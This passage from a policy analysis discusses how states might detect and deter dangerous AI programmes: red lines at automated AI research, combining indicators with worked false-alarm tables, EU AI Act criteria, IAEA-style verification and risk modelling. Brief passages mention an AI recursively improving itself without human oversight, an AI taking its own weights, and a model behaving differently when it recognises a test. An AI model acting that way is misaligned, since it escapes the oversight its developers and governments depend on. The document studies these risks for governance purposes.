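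RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives that don't need a line. Mazarr proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while investing in intelligence and in defences against the harm AI might do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise propose making the American AI industry more resilient, modelled on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A government that trusted its defences would have less need to know exactly how far its rival had got, but it would still need a rough idea, and Mazarr says intelligence on AI should become more important than reporting on foreign armies.

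### Does the line have to be precise?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics ask too much of a red line. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were designing the next generation of AI by themselves, even if nobody could say exactly when this began. A line as empty as "AGI" would not work, but states could start with a vague one and clarify it through ongoing talks. If talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

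Their main example is cyberwar. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, but they haven't specified how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, and Hendrycks and Khoja infer that rivals don't want to find out where the limit is. They also point out that the law constrains people every day with vague words like "reasonable". They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoid such words, particularly fragile.

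The examples show that a threat can work without a precise threshold, which answers part of the RAND critique. They do much less to answer Arnold's objection, because a vague threshold is tolerable when everyone can see the event. If an attack blacked out Chicago, the United States would be unsure whether the damage justified nuclear retaliation, but it would know that the blackout had happened. A laboratory that stopped relying on its human researchers might look the same from outside as it did the week before.

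The legal example has a similar weakness. Drivers can accept a duty to take reasonable care because a court decides afterwards whether they met it, using evidence that both sides had to disclose, and the decision can be appealed. Under MAIM, the state that suspects a violation would also judge it, using secret evidence, and would have to act before any harm occurred.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. OpenAI's figures offer some support, since they show at least seven months of partial automation without a leap. But forecasts for the last stage are untested, and a rival can respond only once it notices the recursion, which could be well after it begins. Hendrycks and Khoja allow for this by suggesting that inspections could support earlier lines if recursion proves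 too late. This largely concedes the point to Abecassis, who also wants earlier lines.

They are also right that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. Even a government that had never heard of MAIM might panic and attack. This defends MAIM against the charge that it creates the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone could police a line at automated research.

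Their answer to the circularity is that a state reveals hostile intentions when it refuses inspections and fortifies its AI projects. But Clymer and colleagues recommend that every leading developer protect its software against highly sophisticated attackers, so that neither thieves nor the AI can take it. A company that followed this sensible advice could look to a rival's spies as if it were preparing a bid for dominance. Sabotage can also reduce transparency, as it did in Iran, where inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium after the strikes of June 2025. That is a single case, and Iran had earlier accepted strict inspections in return for sanctions relief, but it suggests that threats alone may not persuade many states to accept inspections.

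### Limits that developers proposed in 2026

Some of the people building these systems want limits on their development. In September 2026 Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Fortune). In November OpenAI proposed that laboratories track and publicly disclose signs that AI is accelerating its own development. The same month, Pachocki proposed a "first limit on development", which laboratories would pass only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring their models (*OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, Hindustan Times).

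Anthropic responded in December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's own record of prediction error and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers the measure an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. He also notes that it does not account for reinforcement learning, through which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

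Reports like these would give a rival state far more information than its spies could easily collect, but only about companies that agreed to publish honestly, and not about secret government projects.

### Automated research and enrichment compared

A state could gain a large advantage without fully automating its research, so the line fails the test of necessity. OpenAI and Anthropic found flaws in internet encryption while people still worked on their models, and a government that had found them first could have kept them secret and read its rivals' messages. Clymer and colleagues also say that a dangerous acceleration need not coincide with the automation of research. An enrichment threshold similarly misses plutonium, but inspectors know to watch for plutonium too.

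Automated research is also harder to observe than enriched uranium. An inspector in a laboratory would have to find out who chose the experiments, who read the results and whether anyone could have said no. Clymer and colleagues suggest that governments interview or survey technical staff. This is probably the best available method, but only the laboratory's own government could easily use it, and a rival government would need an informant.

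Automated AI research does worst as a line on discrimination, meaning how well it separates hostile activity from peaceful activity. Hardly anyone needs uranium enriched to 60 percent for peaceful purposes, but a company would want an automated researcher for the same reasons it wants better engineers, and OpenAI has publicly named a date for its own. A rival that treated full automation as an act of aggression would be making threats over a business plan, and it could not infer from that plan that anyone intended to dominate the world.

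Engineers can estimate a breakout time for uranium from known quantities, but estimates of the equivalent lead time for automated AI research range from days to years. OpenAI's task figures suggest that the approach to the line may be visible for longer than the crossing. But a state that responded to the approach would have to threaten companies that might still be months or years from recursive self-improvement.

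A line at automated AI research should outlast a limit on computing power, because it depends on who does the research, not on how many operations a training run takes. But it would be easy to evade. International scientists called in 2024 for a ban on AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and Clymer and colleagues note that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. An engineer who signed off a thousand experiments in an eight-hour day would have less than 30 seconds for each, and the government could still truthfully say that a person had approved them all.

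## Can several indicators be combined into one judgement?

No single indicator can show that an AI programme is dangerous, but officials can consider several together. European regulators can already do this for AI models, and the IAEA does it every year for whole countries. How well it works depends on the rule for combining the indicators, and on whether they provide separate evidence or measure the same thing.

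### The European Union's list

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below the Act's computing threshold as posing systemic risk after an "overall assessment" of the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, these criteria include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business customers and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

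The annex gives the criteria no weights, so officials must decide, for example, whether high autonomy makes up for having few users. The AI Act Service Desk advises that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for reach, the Commission presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

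A model's reach has little to do with weapons. Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias, since a slightly slanted chatbot could shift public opinion if millions of people used it. They think this kind of harm is almost certainly happening already but could not plausibly become a catastrophe by itself. A model with ten users, all in one weapons laboratory, would have almost no reach. The list helps the Commission decide which models to regulate, but designating a model doesn't show which danger it poses.

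The Act also defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model could therefore stop qualifying once better ones appeared, even though it was no less dangerous. The same could happen with a rising computing threshold.

### One conclusion about a whole country

For two decades, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material countries had declared, at declared sites. After the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991, the agency began to look more widely. The IAEA (2014) says its present approach, the *state-level concept*, considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities "as a whole".

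*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that IAEA analysts compare three kinds of information: what the country reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports, scientific papers and information from other governments. A country that lied about its uranium would have to make the lie fit the inspectors' measurements and the public record.

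The analysts express their judgement as a sentence rather than a score. The IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions* sets out two main versions. If the agency has finished its evaluation and found no sign of diverted or undeclared material, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". If it is still checking for undeclared material, it concludes this only about *declared* material. The stronger conclusion also requires the country to have accepted an *additional protocol*, which gives inspectors more information and access. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had one that year, and that the agency reached the stronger conclusion for 75 of them and the weaker one for 61.

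The IAEA uses the weaker wording for 61 countries because it has more checking to do, not because it suspects them of building bombs. It can withhold its full assurance from so many countries because the consequence is mild.

This freedom to judge has caused disagreements among member states. *Lexical History of the State-level Concept* (2021) describes how discussions became tense after these came to light in 2012. Some governments feared that the agency would judge countries subjectively. A judgement about a whole country is harder to defend against a government that dislikes it than a measurement of enriched uranium, which an inspector can repeat.

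### Counting the errors

A numerical example shows how much the rule for combining indicators matters. Suppose officials watch 10,000 AI programmes, of which 100 are dangerous. They look for three signs: a dangerous capability, wide access to it, and evidence of harmful intent. Each sign appears in 80 percent of the dangerous programmes and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Within each group, the signs are *independent*, meaning that the presence of one makes the others neither more nor less likely.

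If officials raise an alarm only when all three signs appear, they catch 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of the dangerous programmes, and wrongly accuse 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, of the harmless ones. If any one sign is enough, they catch 99 percent of the dangerous programmes, because they miss one only when all three signs are absent, but they also wrongly accuse 27 percent of the harmless ones.

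| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous programmes caught, of 100 | False alarms among 9,900 harmless programmes | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign, with no others checked | 80 | 990 | 7 percent |
| Any one of the three signs | 99 | 2,683 | 4 percent |
| At least two signs | 90 | 277 | 24 percent |
| All three signs | 51 | 10 | 84 percent |

Requiring all three signs before raising an alarm makes alarms believable but misses about half of the dangerous programmes. Raising an alarm for any one sign misses almost none, but 96 out of 100 alarms are false, and officials would probably soon stop taking them seriously. Most alarms under this rule are false because harmless programmes are much more common, even though each sign is eight times as likely to appear in a dangerous programme as in a harmless one.

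The share of alarms that are right also depends on how common dangerous programmes are. If one programme in a thousand were dangerous, an alarm based on all three signs would be right only 34 percent of the time. If one in ten were, it would be right 98 percent of the time. Nobody knows the figure for AI. A government that already believes its rival is hostile will in effect assume a high one, and may treat an alarm as near proof when a neutral observer would consider it a reason to ask questions.

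### When the signs move together

Real indicators are unlikely to be independent. For example, a vaccine institute funded by an army might have an excellent biology model, share it with partner laboratories, and ask it questions that resemble weapons research. All three indicators would then have the same innocent cause, the institute's vaccine work.

Suppose that one harmless programme in a hundred is like this, while each sign still appears in 10 percent of harmless programmes overall. The rule requiring all three signs then produces about 106 false alarms instead of 10. The share of its alarms that are correct falls from 84 to 32 percent, although each sign is as accurate as before.

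Dangerous programmes can also escape every check. If ten of the hundred are secret projects that hide everything, officials can catch at most 90, even if they treat any one sign as enough. Correlation can sometimes help, because when signs tend to appear together in dangerous programmes, all three are more likely to be present. But if the three signs always appeared together, checking all of them would be no better than checking one.

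*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop of 22 experts, reports that most current models of AI risk assume the quantities they combine are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Ren and colleagues found a similar overlap between weapons knowledge and general ability, so high scores on ten benchmarks may be little more evidence than a high score on one. Allowing for the overlaps is laborious because n quantities have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which means 10 pairs for five quantities and 45 for ten.

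### Modelling the path from ability to harm

The workshop compared two more elaborate ways of combining evidence. One starts from a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a hospital's computers. Modellers use past attacks to estimate how often such attacks happen and how much damage they do without AI. They then ask experts how much an AI model with particular test scores would change each estimate. The experts give ranges, and a computer repeatedly draws values from them to produce a range for the yearly damage.

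For cyberattacks, modellers have applied this to four quantities: the number of attackers, how often each attacks, their chance of success, and the damage from a successful attack. The expected damage is the product of the four. If AI raised each by 50%, the expected damage would be about five times as great (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). A test that measured only the chance of success would detect only a 50% increase.

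Other modellers use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes and effects in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. They can include the link between writing malware and evading detection, instead of assuming the two are independent, as well as the strength of a target's defences. The network can estimate the probability that a danger exceeds a set limit, and officials could use that estimate to trigger an audit or a pause. But a factor with three yes-or-no influences needs eight probabilities, one for each combination, and a factor with ten needs 1,024. Experts would have to supply most of them. Standard networks also can't directly represent feedback, as when defenders respond to an attack and the attackers change tactics.

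Neither approach can yet be checked against real events. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI modellers worry about haven't happened. The workshop's participants therefore expected to need several models with different assumptions, much as weather forecasters combine several models. Agreement between the models would increase confidence in their results, and comparing models that disagreed would show which assumptions matter most. Even models that gave very different estimates of damage might identify the same defence as the most helpful.

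This seems the best approach available, but agreement between the models is less reassuring if they all rely on the same benchmarks and the same few experts. One proposal, to use AI models in place of scarce experts, would make this worse because the estimates would come from systems much like those being assessed.

Participants also thought that many current methods underestimate the total risk because they cover only some of the ways an attack could happen. This matters little when officials are deciding which defence to fund first, but a lot when they want assurance that a model is safe. The participants hoped that combining many weak signals could at least give estimates of the right order of magnitude. An estimate that may be ten times too high or too low can't show whether a model is slightly above or below a limit, but it could show that one danger is thousands of times greater than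 another.

### Graded responses

Instead of choosing one rule for an alarm, officials could vary their response with the number of signs. In the example with independent signs, the 10,000 programmes divide like this:

| Signs present | Programmes | Of which dangerous | Chance that a given programme is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,218 | 1 | 0.01 percent |
| One | 2,415 | 10 | 0.4 percent |
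| Two | 306 | 38 | 13 percent |
| Three | 61 | 51 | 84 percent |

Let p be the chance that a programme is dangerous, B the benefit of acting if it is, and C the cost of acting if it isn't. A response is worth making when

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

With one sign, an action is justified only if its benefit is at least about 250 times its cost. A request to see a company's test results might well qualify, because it costs little and could prevent a great deal of harm. With two signs, the benefit has to be about seven times the cost, which could justify an inspection or a delay to a model's release. With three signs, the benefit only has to be a fifth of the cost.

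Sabotage requires more certainty, because a mistaken attack on a rival's data centre could start a war. If a mistaken attack did ten times as much harm as a justified one prevented, a government would need to be at least 91 percent sure. Three signs would not provide that much certainty, even under the example's generous assumptions.

Officials can also vary how closely they check. In *Trust but Quantify*, a study of how to measure the intensity of verification in arms control, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) note that verification tools are not all equal. Daley wants any agreement that limits AI training to include graduated consequences, such as closer inspections or the loss of market access. He also wants both sides to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach.

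A single threshold is easier to announce than a graded scheme, and officials who ignore it have to explain why. Under a graded scheme, officials can always delay by asking for one more report, and a state that knows the thresholds can stop just short of each one. But Israel's experience with Iran suggests that a single threshold does not force anyone to act. Graded responses make the most sense for mild measures, which can begin on weak evidence. For measures as drastic as sabotage, a government would need to decide beforehand what evidence is enough, because it would judge this poorly in a crisis.

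### Who sets the weights?

Counting indicators treats them all as equally important, which is itself a choice. Suppose evaluators score a popular commercial chatbot 9 out of 10 for capability, 8 for access and 1 for intent, and a small military targeting project 3, 1 and 9. With equal weights, the chatbot scores higher, at 6.0 against 4.3. If intent counts for 60 percent and the other two for 20 percent each, the targeting project scores higher, at 6.2 against 4.0. Someone mainly worried about terrorists would probably prefer equal weights, while someone living near the front line would probably want intent to count for more.

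Experts can estimate risks, but how much risk to accept is a political question. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, helped found the study of technological risk. He recommended that nuclear power cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people, because people accept similar risks in ordinary life. But he thought that in a democracy the technologist's job was only to estimate the risk.

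Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations now make the political decision too. They say that fear of an arms race with China and speculative talk of human extinction are used to justify lower safety standards for military AI than engineers have long required of other defence systems. Supporters defend these lower standards as a way to stay ahead of China, but Khlaaf and Myers West argue that, ironically, they may put the United States at a disadvantage.

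Khlaaf and Myers West's criticism is fair when applied to companies that sell AI to armed forces while helping to define how safe it must be. It is much less fair when applied to organisations such as MIRI, which also worries about extinction but wants to ban most large training runs. They are also mainly concerned with whether an army's own systems are safe enough to use, not with detecting a rival's. But the same pressure could distort a combined judgement about rivals, because a government afraid of falling behind has a motive to give each indicator more weight when judging a rival than when judging itself.

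Gupta and Reddie worry more about large firms. If regulators can assess a model only through access that its developer controls, the developer influences which evidence exists and which risks seem important. Large firms can also afford reports and secure facilities, while small laboratories often can't. Adding more indicators could make this worse if only the largest companies can supply the data. Gupta and Reddie would therefore give independent researchers and civil society a say in deciding what counts as dangerous. They also point to the harm that imported surveillance systems do to people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which rules based on computing power don't take into account.

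Companies already make some of these decisions alone. One developer reviewed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets its thresholds at "material uplift" without saying how much uplift counts as material.

Some participants at the risk-modelling workshop suggested that developers produce the first risk models and outside evaluators then challenge them. Participants also warned against letting one organisation advise a developer and later audit it. They saw some appeal in a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together results from many independent models. But the panel works by consensus, and governments that prefer conservative estimates have put pressure on it. An AI panel would face the same pressure from governments and from some of the world's richest companies.

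### What could outsiders check?

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries and asked whether each could work for AI. The most practical was a database of public information. The IAEA's version automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and analysts check the results for the countries they cover. Independent researchers could build an AI version without anyone's permission, and it could track model releases, patents, research papers and chip shipments.

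She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. Developers already publish system cards and could add known cases of misuse, announcements that they are taking part in outside audits, and detailed results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She rates full inventories of data-centre hardware as least feasible, because no international body has the power to demand them.

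Krawec recommends that AI verification combine public sources, voluntary disclosures and third-party measurements, modelled on the IAEA's three streams of information. These can be used to check each other only if they are reasonably independent. Much of the public information about AI comes from developers' own announcements, so it would often agree with their voluntary disclosures simply because both come from the developers. Third-party measurements would provide a more independent check, but they are the type of information outsiders have least of.

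Physical evidence is also scarcer for AI. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use neutron detection to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one with the same first stage, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026). But a model's weights give no outward sign of whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. An inspector could run the model, but it might behave differently if it recognised the test.

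Outsiders need to check different things under different agreements. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) separates two kinds of nuclear verification that AI proposals tend to mix up. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian programme stays civilian. In arms control, rival states check each other's compliance with limits they have negotiated. A regulator checking whether a cloud company's customers are training dangerous models has a job like the IAEA's, while China and the United States would be checking each other, as in arms control. Panda and McKeon say that political problems have obstructed nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same for AI.

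Some technical problems may be easier than they were for missiles. An article in Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one country run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without revealing the data. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, also argues that rules on AI development can be verified, though the company builds tools for this and would benefit from their success. Cryptographic methods can show that a country has told the truth about the computing it has declared, but not that it has no secret data centre. The IAEA's two conclusions differ in the same way, since one covers only declared nuclear material and the other covers all nuclear material in the country.

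Daley thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and a joint technical body checks the records. Even brief reports, collected over months, could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. Each side would therefore limit what it shared, leaving doubts about compliance. Opponents of the treaty would use those doubts to demand closer inspection, which would increase the fear of spying.

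Daley expects such opponents to exploit real technical uncertainty. During the talks on banning nuclear tests, some argued that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off inside a huge cavity. This was physically possible, but they emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley proposes that both sides test the monitoring tools together before they take up fixed positions, and measure what the tools detect and what information they leak. An international group of scientists spent two decades on comparable work for nuclear tests. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises.

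The checks would also have to work while a model was still in training. If inspectors discovered a banned run only after it finished, the country could already have copied the model, and there would be no stockpile for them to seize.
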